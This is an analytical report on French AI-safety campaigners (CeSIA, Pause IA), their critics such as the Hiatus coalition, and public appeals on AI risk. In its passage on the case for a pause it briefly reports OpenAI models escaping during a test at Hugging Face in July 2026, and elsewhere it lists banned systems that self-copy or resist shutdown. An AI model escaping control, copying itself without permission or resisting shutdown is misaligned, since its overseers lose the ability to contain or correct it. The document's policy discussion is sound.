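That summer the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a model treaty on advanced AI. More than 25 specialists in international governance, including CeSIA, helped draft it. Readers can build and download their own version from its parts. CeSIA worked on the red lines, and its examples of what states should prohibit are autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and the circumvention of human control.

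A model treaty binds nobody, and verification will be the hard part. Inspectors can look for a missile silo, but to enforce a ban on circumventing human control, someone must define the act and detect it inside a private company's computers. CeSIA accepts that prohibitions are not enough without an institution to enforce them. The three bans alone would not stop a company from training a more capable model, which is what Pause IA wants to prevent.

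## Pause IA: a halt to frontier development

Pause IA wants all training of more capable models to stop. It belongs to PauseAI, a movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023 with a Discord server and a weekly call.

### Maxime Fournes and the French association

The French branch developed around Maxime Fournes, an engineer with about ten years' experience in deep learning, the technique behind current AI. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the jump in AI capabilities after 2022 persuaded him that dangers most people thought were decades away were close. He took a sabbatical to decide how to respond and joined PauseAI in November 2023. He worked full-time without pay for the next two years, mostly building the French association. According to an old team list on a test copy of PauseAI's website, he also led the international team that welcomes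 new members.

In December 2025 Fournes became chief executive of PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups. Clémence Peyrot, a former campaign manager at the animal advocacy group PAZ, succeeded him in France.

By mid-2026 PauseAI counted more than 15 national groups. Its leaders called Pause IA the first that could support itself, with staff on its own payroll, ten new local groups since December and more than a hundred paying members. The whole international movement had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, less than twice what CeSIA planned to spend in its first year. In June 2026 PauseAI's leaders warned that their money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year to keep the central team going and about $1 million to expand as planned. Fournes soon reported a donation that would cover about two more months, and said the organisation would rely on volunteers again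 if the rest did not come.

Pause IA is only partly independent. It has its own governance and teams, but the notice for Peyrot's post, PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, makes the director responsible to the movement's Global Organizing Director. National groups use the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw, and they may not contradict its public positions. The French members could therefore not drop the demand for a pause and keep the name. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with different leaders.)

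### The case for stopping

Pause IA's supporters think nobody should build a system more capable than today's, because nobody can yet show that it would stay under human control. They put the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does with a new medicine, but they want it met before training and not just before sale. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives them some support on the timing. The OpenAI models escaped during a test, so a check at the moment of sale would have come too late.

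PauseAI's leaders then describe the same coordination problem as CeSIA. They divide the people who keep the race going into those who do not know about the danger, those who know but think they cannot stop alone, and those who are willing to gamble. Information may be enough to persuade the first group to stop, while a treaty lets the second group stop together with others and binds the third.

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, explains politicians' silence in a similar way. A fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money in a year when everyone does, but goes out of business if he is the only one who loses. A politician who warns about AI before colleagues do takes the same risk of being alone. PauseAI wants to make it safe for politicians to give the warning by showing that many voters share the concern.

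At least one large developer accepts much of this diagnosis. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a worldwide system that would let companies slow or suspend development without fear that a rival would overtake them, as franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026) reported. This is evidence that competition constrains the companies. But Anthropic asked for the means to pause together, which is much less than a pause now, and a company can keep training until such a system exists.

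Much of the disagreement is over how a pause would end. If there is no accepted way to show that a model is safe, a halt "until it is safe" has no end date. Supporters can reply that a burden of proof should work this way, and that it would give companies a strong reason to fund the missing science. Anyone who shares LeCun's view of language models will expect a pause only to delay or prevent useful medicines and tools. Pause IA worries instead that companies will gain influence over their regulators and get the pause lifted too early.

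### Who would stop, and how anyone would know

Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* sets out how the association thinks a halt could work. The few laboratories that train the most capable systems would have to stop, while people could go on using the AI they already have. Pause IA thinks AI is easier to regulate than oil or chemicals because the systems it fears are not yet part of everyday life and the companies building them employ few people.

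Governments would control computing power because they can count chips but cannot measure danger directly. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. The AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. To perform ten times that number in 100 days, a laboratory would need about 29,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. It would be hard to hide that many chips and the electricity they need, which would be enough for a town.

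The supply chain is also narrow. Pause IA points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It says that only the Taiwanese firm TSMC can manufacture the most advanced chips and that only Nvidia designs the most powerful ones. The claim about Nvidia is overstated, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, but those chips also depend on ASML's machines.

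Pause IA says little about detecting violations of a halt, except that governments could track specialised chips as they track nuclear materials. Sellers would have to register each chip, owners would have to account for it, and inspectors would have to visit data centres. The comparison with uranium fails at inspection, because highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, while the chips that train a frontier model can also be used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors would need to know not only where the chips were but also what they were computing. A register would not contain that information, and the laboratories would object to showing their code.

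PauseAI was more specific when it called a protest in Amsterdam for 13 December 2025. It wanted ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence and accept checks by an independent Dutch regulator. PauseAI noted that ASML had already blocked some exports on security grounds and could shut its machines down remotely. This could enforce a moratorium, but only indirectly, because ASML sells to chip manufacturers, not AI laboratories. TSMC would have to impose the same condition on Nvidia, and Nvidia on its own customers. Shutting down lithography machines would also not affect the chips already in data centres.

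### China, open-weight models and better algorithms

The usual objection is that if the West pauses, China wins. When the movement was, in its words, still fairly new, Pause IA argued that a worldwide agreement was not yet strictly necessary, because a pause in the United States, or even in California alone, would cover the leaders, and China seemed to be well behind. Yet in the same passage it warned that when one country regulates alone, AGI research in a neighbouring country threatens its national security, and its government must either stop that research or give up its own rules. The two claims are consistent only while China is far behind, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind.

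PauseAI has since changed its answer. Its leaders now say they are asking for a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause. They argue that China might want a treaty too, since it added loss of control to the risks in its 2025 safety framework and leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe. They also mention reports of a $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres, and admit that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. The Chinese documents are good evidence that officials in Beijing have thought about the risk, but they don't show whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which is also unclear for Washington.

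No treaty can recall open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and modify. People can improve a downloaded model with far less computing power than it took to train, possibly below any limit that inspectors could enforce. Defenders of the pause can answer that it concerns future models and that existing ones have not caused a catastrophe, but a serious treaty would still have to restrict publication as well as training. This would bring it into conflict with companies such as Mistral, which publishes many of its models.

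Better algorithms are a harder problem for hardware controls. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halves each year, the run that took 29,000 chips takes about 3,600 after three years and 900 after five. The legal limit would have to fall at the same pace, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres. Limits on chips would slow this progress somewhat, because researchers need large computers to test new algorithms, but would not stop it. Hardware controls therefore look better suited to a pause of a few years than to one that lasts until someone proves that a model is safe, which may take much longer.

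### Treaties that worked, more or less

Pause IA answers the charge of naivety with a list of treaties. The most impressive is the Montreal Protocol, since emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. However, manufacturers of those gases could sell substitutes, and a company told to stop training frontier models has nothing comparable to sell. The Biological Weapons Convention has 185 parties by Pause IA's count, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. An AI treaty without inspection would invite similar secret violations.

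Human cloning is the most interesting case on the list. A non-binding United Nations declaration called for a ban, some 60 countries then passed full or partial bans, and nobody has confirmed a cloned human. Pause IA concludes that a series of national laws might be enough for other dangerous technologies. But there was never much money in cloning people. PauseAI's leaders now concede that earlier moratoria such as this one did not need a strong public movement, whereas a pause on AI does because the incentives to continue are so strong.

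Pause IA also argues from decision theory that when the stakes are high enough, even a small chance of success justifies the effort. The reasoning is sound, but it applies to any plan that might prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't help a volunteer choose between plans. Pause IA partly acknowledges this by addressing readers who have no better strategy to propose, but CeSIA thinks it has one.

### The counter-report

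Pause IA answered the Commission de l'IA's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("our ambition for France"), with a counter-report titled *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"). Fourteen experts and five organisations backed it, though 14 experts are too few to show what specialists in general believed.

The published positions of the Artificial Intelligence Commission and Pause IA conflict over the race to develop frontier AI. The Commission wanted heavy public investment so that France would not fall behind. Pause IA regards the race as the danger, and another well-funded competitor makes it harder for the rest to stop. The Commission could reply that France is too small to affect how fast others move, and that a country without its own models will have no say over those who have them. By Pause IA's own reasoning, a halt in the United States would achieve most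 of what it wants, so French spending may matter less to its case than the disagreement suggests.

Pause IA puts support for a pause at nearly 70% and treats that support as a mandate. The Commission also cited a poll showing that a pause was popular, but recommended going faster.

Pause IA and the Commission come closest on institutions. The Commission proposed a World AI Organization with binding standards, and Pause IA points to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for evaluating AI systems. Pause IA could be satisfied with such a body only if it had the power to refuse a whole class of models. Pause IA also warns that companies escape regulation by getting seats at the regulators' table. Arthur Mensch of Mistral sat on the Commission, though its role was only advisory.

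### Protests, pledges and emails

By the end of 2025, Pause IA's protests had led to about 30 articles in the French press. Before the Paris summit, the group planned a conference for more than 200 people. In December 2025, Fournes and Jérémy Perret were due to speak for the movement at a large AI conference in Paris.

The association was more active in 2026. Before the municipal elections, it asked candidates to sign AI safety pledges, which brought it national press coverage. Mayors have no power over the training of frontier models, so the pledges were mainly a way to get local politicians to take a position. The association then ran a campaign around the G7 summit and turned the materials into a kit for groups in other countries.

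Pause IA's largest effort that spring was the French part of an international campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". It published a survey, which Le Monde reported, and an opinion article in Le Nouvel Obs. It recruited six partner organisations and collected more than 70 testimonies. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to chosen decision-makers with a tool that takes less than a minute to use. Demonstrators gathered in three French cities at the same time.

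PauseAI reported these figures itself and gave no attendance for the three demonstrations. But it calls a London march of February 2026, with 300 participants, the largest AI safety protest to date. If that is right, no French protest up to mid-2026 had drawn more than 300 people. makesense's *Pause IA*, a listing on a recruitment site, says the association had not yet supplied any measure of its impact.

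Pause IA says it also talks directly with government bodies. The best documented meetings with elected officials took place in Brussels, where eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference that PauseAI held there in February 2026. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the EU's Code of Practice towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability, which is still well short of a pause. Another member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners but told them she needed more public support.

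PauseAI's leaders often cite Bricmont's answer because their strategy rests on it. They believe that good briefings fail when politicians have no voters who care about the subject. In June 2026, however, the US government briefly banned Anthropic's Fable model without any mass movement behind the ban. Fournes conceded that politicians can act without public pressure, but maintained that a lasting international pause needs it. He added that one executive can undo what another did overnight. His narrower claim is more plausible, but only an actual pause could test it.

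Later in 2026 Fournes saw a sudden opportunity and told supporters to drop everything for a few days, contact journalists and politicians, and join protests. By September French writers with little sympathy for the movement were discussing its central demand. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, Noyon (2026) counted himself among the sceptics but admitted some doubt that they could dismiss the possibility of catastrophe. He was responding to a wave of talk about pauses and coordinated slowdowns, and he linked to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pause IA had been demanding a pause for more than two years by then, but sceptics in Paris may well have listened more to Amodei.

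### Pause IA and CeSIA

Pause IA and CeSIA agree about the danger, the coordination problem and the need for binding international rules. They disagree about what should happen while nobody can measure the risk. Companies would continue training models while experts work out the thresholds that CeSIA wants, whereas a pause would halt that training.

The gap is smaller in practice than in the slogans, because Fournes describes the pause as a means to an end. He says the movement's real product is a large body of citizens who understand catastrophic risk. Those citizens would also help to win red lines or an international agency. He argues that people can rally around a single demand, and that a precise one makes it harder for politicians to co-opt the movement. He also thinks a pause is the right policy. Still, an official who reads his explanation may decide that the pause is an opening bid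 and offer something smaller.

In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a survey by the polling company OpinionWay, 42% of respondents wanted either to slow AI development sharply or to pause it temporarily. Fournes took the survey as proof that Pause IA's public already exists and only needs organising. But the 42% combines two answers, and respondents who want a slowdown may be content with CeSIA's programme.

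Pause IA and CeSIA differ more in tone. CeSIA shows officials examples of recorded failures and leaves out the theory. Fournes told an interviewer that developers are trying to build a "God-like entity" that would most likely kill everyone, and he has written that he would be happy to see more people "freaking out". Because Pause IA states its fears openly, people who meet it won't feel misled later. But the parliamentary rapporteurs had little patience with this kind of language. The jobs campaign is closer to CeSIA's approach because it starts with a worry people already have before moving on to catastrophe.

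CeSIA works with regulators and laboratory staff, while Pause IA defends protests outside the laboratories. PauseAI's leaders see this as a division of labour and are happy to let policy organisations adapt the message for officials. Yoshua Bengio signed CeSIA's open letter to the European Commission, but according to Fournes he keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. Stuart Russell signed the same letter and gave the main speech at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament.

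## Critics who put present harms first

Trade unions, human rights groups and environmental associations also oppose the spread of AI in France, and together they have far more members than CeSIA and Pause IA. They object to what AI already does to jobs, public services and the environment, and rarely mention catastrophe. Some critics who share these objections think that talk of human extinction makes those harms harder to fight.

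### The Hiatus coalition

More than twenty such organisations launched a coalition called Hiatus a few days before the Paris summit of February 2025. Le Monde published the coalition's founding manifesto on 6 February as an opinion article, *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique* (2025). La Quadrature du Net, an association that defends civil liberties online, posted the text the next day as *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), with a promise of joint actions over the following months to turn the manifesto into policy.

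La Quadrature du Net is itself a member. Its spokesperson, Raquel Radaut, is one of the 22 initial signatories listed in Hiatus' *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, each from a different organisation. Four represent unions: Solidaires, SNES-FSU (secondary teachers), the Syndicat de la Magistrature (judges) and the Syndicat des avocats de France (lawyers). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the anti-globalisation group Attac, Agir pour l'environnement and Scientifiques en rébellion also signed. So did Framasoft, which promotes free software, and L'Atelier Paysan, which helps farmers build their own tools. Neither CeSIA nor Pause IA is on the list.

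The signatories say AI intensifies the exploitation of the people who build and maintain it, many of them in poor countries. In other work, from farming to the arts, they see workers losing skills and control over their tools while managers watch them more closely. They expect public services to become more dependent on technology suppliers, and they think AI accompanies budget cuts. They also say nobody has had time to observe what happens when hospitals and schools hand important tasks to machines.

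The signatories' environmental argument is that more powerful AI needs more chips and data centres, which need more mining, water and electricity. They connect this to corporate power. They argue that only technology multinationals and the military-industrial complex could gather the data and capital required.

They also reject the AI race with the United States and China. They write that Europe will probably never catch up, so the public money that the Commission de l'IA recommended spending would be wasted. Pause IA also rejects the race, but because it fears that the winner could not control what it had built.

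Hiatus demands democratic control of AI and a "drastic limitation" of its uses, although its members leave open whether some applications serve the public. Pause IA, by contrast, would stop the training of new frontier models but let people keep using the existing ones, which Hiatus objects to. CeSIA wants to add stronger checks to the AI Act, while Hiatus regards the Act as a way to promote a growing market.

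The manifesto contains no figures and makes much of its case through rhetorical questions. Bortzmeyer (2025), who generally agrees with the organisations behind it, thought it criticised the wrong thing by giving AI too large a role. Managers monitored staff closely and governments cut services long before ChatGPT, so banning chatbots would not undo harms that have other causes, such as the closure of a benefits office because of budget cuts.

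Other groups have since taken up similar themes. On 5 November 2026, the Paris branch of Les Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement, held an evening against AI just before two European days of protest against data centres. *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l'IA-bsurde*, in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, lists one round table on mining, speculation and exploitation and another on imperialism, "technofascism" and AI in farming. Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-industrial group, goes further and rejects AI outright, arguing that it makes its users stupid.

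The musician Laura Operti founded the collective IA Réveillons-nous after discovering that a client had hired her to play pieces composed by AI. La Brèche (2026) reported from the collective's press conference on 4 December that she refused and has since given up her career. The collective has petitioned the Conseil économique, social et environnemental, a state advisory body, for a citizens' convention on AI. The mathematician Cédric Villani spoke in support and said that AI tools should belong to the whole community instead of a few companies.

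### Who gains from the fear

Someone can hold all these views and still believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. Critics call their case against talk of catastrophe the distraction argument, and it concerns the effects of such talk in the meantime.

These critics first argue that warnings of catastrophe serve as advertising, since a company that says its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The technology journalist Thibault Prévost wrote a book on this theme, *Les Prophètes de l'IA*. Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights* gives its subtitle, on why Silicon Valley "sells" the apocalypse, and notes that some of the people who grew rich from the software then called for a moratorium on research.

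The next step in the argument concerns attention, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time. Benoit (2026) argued in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* that the "deliberately vague" idea of existential risk makes people forget the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. Noyon added the financial bubble, the concentration of wealth and military uses to the list of neglected subjects.

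The critics' final objection concerns who gets to decide. A nurse can assess what a scheduling program does to a hospital ward, and a judge can tell whether software belongs in a courtroom, but neither can say when an unreleased model becomes uncontrollable. If this becomes the main question, authority passes to the few people who can study such models, most of whom work for the developers or need their permission. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in the CGT union's magazine NVO, argues that belief in extinction lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence the rules for their own industry.

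The events of September 2026 made these arguments more persuasive. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and nearly all the American AI companies soon agreed with him. In *« Dario a raison »*, Baba Aissa (2026) asked why they agreed so closely, and why at that moment. Noyon noticed that the warnings were growing more urgent as the companies got closer to listing on the stock market.

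A fear can be justified even if companies profit from it. NVO is wrong to claim that research has "tirelessly" refuted the fear of catastrophic AI risk, since Bengio and Hinton take it seriously. The argument that this fear distracts from present harms can also serve industry. LeCun used it while he worked for Meta, one of the multinationals that Hiatus wants to restrain.

Noyon, who is closer to the critics, compares the dispute with an older one about the climate. Ten years ago, people accused those who described a "hothouse" planet of dramatising the problem and neglecting who would suffer, when, and to whose benefit. More careful accounts of unequal damage then took over, but the possibility of sudden tipping points remained. He also recalls that many geologists were slow to accept that humans could alter the atmosphere because they were used to thinking in very long cycles. He wonders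 whether his own amusement at talk of a "god in a box" is the same kind of mistake.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, makes a more careful version of the objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but think arguments from superintelligence are too weak to guide policy. They would focus on making someone answerable for what AI systems do. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and CeSIA could accept most of it.

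### Criticism of the French groups and their funders

French critics have mostly criticised California's AI industry and the press. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Prévost (2026) called a week of extinction stories a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) argued that the real apocalypse is the danger to democracy. The headlines and introductions of these two articles, and of those by Benoit and NVO, do not mention CeSIA or Pause IA. Few, if any, documented French attacks name either group.

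Criticism of effective altruism bears more directly on the campaigners. In *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, Puel (2026) asked how a method for evaluating anti-poverty programmes had ended up serving the AI giants. The article, an interview with Antonin Broi, opens with a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's stock market flotation could direct up to $156 billion towards philanthropy, and mentions the close ties between the movement and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Broi had already written about the movement for the French journal Futuribles. In *Effective Altruism*, Broi (2026) observed that the movement can now direct money, set priorities and influence research agendas in some fields. He connected the call for a pause to these controversies, but also described the movement as extremely varied.

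Neither article is about French groups, but the concern applies to CeSIA. Florent Berthet once ran the movement's French branch, and several of CeSIA's donors are close to it. Because of such donors, a young researcher may find money more easily for work on loss of control than for work on software that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks, and after a few years there will be more experts on loss of control.

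A more awkward problem could arise if Anthropic's shareholders become major donors to AI safety, because groups that want the law to restrain the company could come to depend on its share price. CeSIA names no AI company among its main funders, but its donors' wealth could still come from one, which is a reason for CeSIA to publish how much each donor gives as well as their names.

### The campaigners' reply

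Campaigners answer that the same rules would address both present and catastrophic harms. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents would bring to light a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide as well as one that helped someone make a weapon. Independent auditors with access to a model could test it for discrimination and dangerous knowledge in the same audit. A company liable for the damage its product causes has a reason to look for both kinds of harm.

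They also say the companies lobby against such rules, which would be odd if the purpose of the fear were to bring them about. Both CeSIA and Pause IA have warned about corporate influence over regulators. The companies' call for a slowdown does not settle the matter, because a pace competitors agree among themselves is very different from a limit an outside inspector can enforce.

The shared rules address only some of each side's concerns. An audit of a frontier model does not reduce a data centre's water use or help the translator who has lost half her clients. The benefit-fraud program may be a simple statistical model, far below the computing threshold at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Liability works badly for catastrophes, since no company could pay for one and there might be nobody left to sue. The two sides' concerns overlap most on misuse and on faults in chatbots that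 millions of people use.

Noyon says that writers who predict extinction tend to give examples that enlarge existing threats, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then draw a conclusion about a superintelligence taking control. He thinks the examples still belong to ordinary struggles for power between people, but the conclusion does not. This helps to locate the overlap, because unions and rights groups already know how to argue about struggles between people.

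### Whether attention is really divided

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone.

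Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter. Items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI less capable of immediate harm. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, where the rise could have been chance.

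One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. Every group in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

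A few alarming headlines do not stop people from worrying about bias or lost jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, and the French critics are mainly concerned with effects on editors, ministers and donors over several years. None of the participants were French. They could also worry about every risk at once, without having to choose between them as a legislator must when deciding which bill to debate.

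*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and finds its premises largely unsupported. Attention to present harms has held steady or even grown alongside talk of extinction, although much of the evidence for this comes from a single analysis published in 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares press coverage with a collection of research on AI risks. Journalists gave more weight than researchers to tangible social damage. Misinformation, for instance, was more prominent in the news than in the research, where it was only the seventh most common category.

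French policy before 2026 also fits the distraction argument poorly. The Commission de l'IA dismissed existential risk but still put investment first. Hiatus's explanation, that governments feared falling behind in a race, accounts for this better. Even the panic of September 2026 prompted a series of French articles about energy, jobs and democracy, though a critic could fairly answer that their opening paragraphs had to deal with extinction.

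### Separate protests

In their 2024 appeal on Manifund, CeSIA's founders listed a polarised public debate among the ways their project could go wrong. They wrote that the fields of AI ethics and AI safety were "somewhat divided" and that they saw "sparks" of this in France. Their remedy was to invite people with different beliefs to the same round tables. The participants they have named since come mostly from companies, public bodies and research institutes, whereas Hiatus draws on unions and activist groups.

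There is no record of a joint action by Hiatus and either CeSIA or Pause IA, or of either side turning down an offer from the other. In November 2026 they protested separately. Pause IA planned a march for nine days after the Soulèvements de la Terre evening, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). The march opposed a race between two governments, while the evening opposed the companies and their data centres.

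Pause IA has the better chance of allying with these critics, because its spring campaign about jobs recruited partner organisations on an issue unions care about. A limit on new data centres could also appeal to both sides, since it would save water and electricity and slow the training of larger models. But joining Hiatus would make it harder for Pause IA to tell officials that it only wants to stop the next generation of models. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* includes among the strongest objections to PauseAI's work that a mass movement might polarise or "turn anti-AI", and concedes that this could happen.

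The clearest French-language example of overlap comes from the Swiss anticapitalist paper solidaritéS. In November 2026 it published *Vers l’IA-pocalypse?*, a sympathetic interview with a comrade who belongs to PauseAI. In the same issue, contributor Antoine Dubiau complained about what debates over an existential threat leave out.

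## French signatories of public appeals on AI risk

CeSIA and Pause IA are small, and public appeals let them draw on the authority of much better-known people. Since 2023, French scientists, former ministers and members of the European Parliament have signed several texts about the dangers of AI, most of them written abroad. The signatures show that concern in France extends beyond the campaigners, but people have signed the same text for very different reasons.

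### The pause letter, March 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they would not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could enforce. The institute gave several separate reasons for stopping, including machine-made propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, so someone who cared about only one of these could still sign.

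In May 2023 the institute published a sample of about 110 of its most prominent signatories. Four had their main post at a French university. Three of them were at Sorbonne University: Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics and AI; Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI; and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor of computer science. The fourth, Constantin Jorel, was at the University of Caen. Seven signatories in the sample had their main post at a British university, three at a Belgian one and two at a German one.

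The rule is crude. It leaves out a director at the French defence group Thales and Nicolas Miailhe, the French founder of the think tank The Future Society, because neither entry names a country. It also leaves out Bengio, who was born in Paris but has made his career in Montreal. The list, though, gives people's employers but not their nationalities.

Bengio wrote at the time, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, that he signed the letter "to alert the public" and probably would not have done so a year earlier, before an "unexpected acceleration" in the field. *Vincent Corruble*, a profile on the OECD's website, mentions a specific interest in AI safety, and Corruble later became CeSIA's scientific director. Chatila's public views are closest to the letter's passage on audited safety rules. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Beneficial AI* (2024), he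 drew a parallel with aviation and argued for putting safety first in the design of AI systems.

Alliance VITA, an association best known for opposing abortion and euthanasia, was among the letter's French critics. Its *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023) dismissed the risk of losing control as "pure science-fiction" and said a moratorium would be impossible to enforce. It also objected that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied €3.5 million of the institute's roughly €4 million in funding in 2021. It quoted Devillers on the unreliability of ChatGPT without mentioning that her name is on the list of signatories. She could hold both views, since millions of people using an unreliable system is one reason to want a pause.

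The essayist Gaspard Koenig wrote that the signatories mainly feared an AI with "une forme de conscience" that would let it break free of its creators. The letter does not mention consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Innerarity was more sympathetic. In *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), he found as many good reasons as confused procedures in the call for a moratorium.

Critics were right to question the signatures. LeCun's name appeared on an early version of the list, and he had to publicly deny that he had signed. The Future of Life Institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a staff member review each name. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. The institute currently lists 31,810 signatures, down from 33,707 in 2024, presumably because it kept removing names.

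A genuine signatory can also doubt that an appeal will succeed. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, said in June 2023 that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*.

### The statement on extinction, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety used only 22 words to call for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

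The Center for AI Safety's statement warns of extinction from AI but does not mention a pause, a law or a treaty, so Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis could sign it and continue building larger models. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with their names and those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. None of the four works in France, and nobody seems to have published a count of the French signatories.

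### The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

CeSIA first argued publicly for red lines in a 2024 op-ed that Bengio supported. Segerie leaves the op-ed out of his 2026 CV, where he lists the Global Call first among his achievements and describes himself as its initiator.

CeSIA organised the call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded. Twenty other organisations helped. The text is about 200 words long and asks governments for an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations among the risks, and adds that meaningful human control will become harder to keep.

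The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not endorse any specific red line, according to its website. The organisers give examples there but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of the examples would ban uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, social scoring or posing as a human being. Others would ban kinds of system, such as one that can copy itself without permission or one that nobody can switch off immediately. A government could accept the bans on uses without considering superintelligence.

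Because the appeal left the lines undefined, people who would have disagreed about a list could still sign it. This also postponed the hardest part of the negotiation. Almost every government can agree that some uses of AI should be forbidden, but they disagree over specific bans, such as one on autonomous weapons.

The organisers timed the launch for the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Bengio mentioned it to the Security Council the same week. CeSIA accurately describes the call as "presented" at both bodies, but no state had to take a position on it.

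*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the launch press release, counted more than 200 prominent individuals, 70 organisations and ten Nobel laureates. The website now counts more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding appeal from the end of 2025, puts the number of Nobel laureates at 12.

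Nine of the 12 won a Nobel Prize themselves: Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Giorgio Parisi, Jennifer Doudna, Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu, Oliver Hart, Juan Manuel Santos and Maria Ressa. The other three held senior posts in organisations that won one. Ahmet Üzümcü directed the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini served on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The IPCC has asked people not to call its scientists Nobel laureates, because the prize went to the organisation.

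CeSIA also claims "10 former heads of state". The organisers' original wording at launch, "heads of state or ministers", was correct. The website's front page shows three former heads of state (Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Francisco Sagasti of Peru), and the others are a former prime minister of Italy and former ministers. The list is impressive without exaggeration, and an official who discovers these errors may doubt the rest of it.

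### French names on the Global Call

The front page shows 65 people. Seven of them work in France or held public office there, compared with six for Italy, four for Britain and one for Germany, counting members of the European Parliament under the country that elected them. The seven are Segerie, Miailhe, Devillers, Jouzel, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, the former environment minister Brice Lalonde, and Thibaut Bruttin, director general of Reporters Without Borders.

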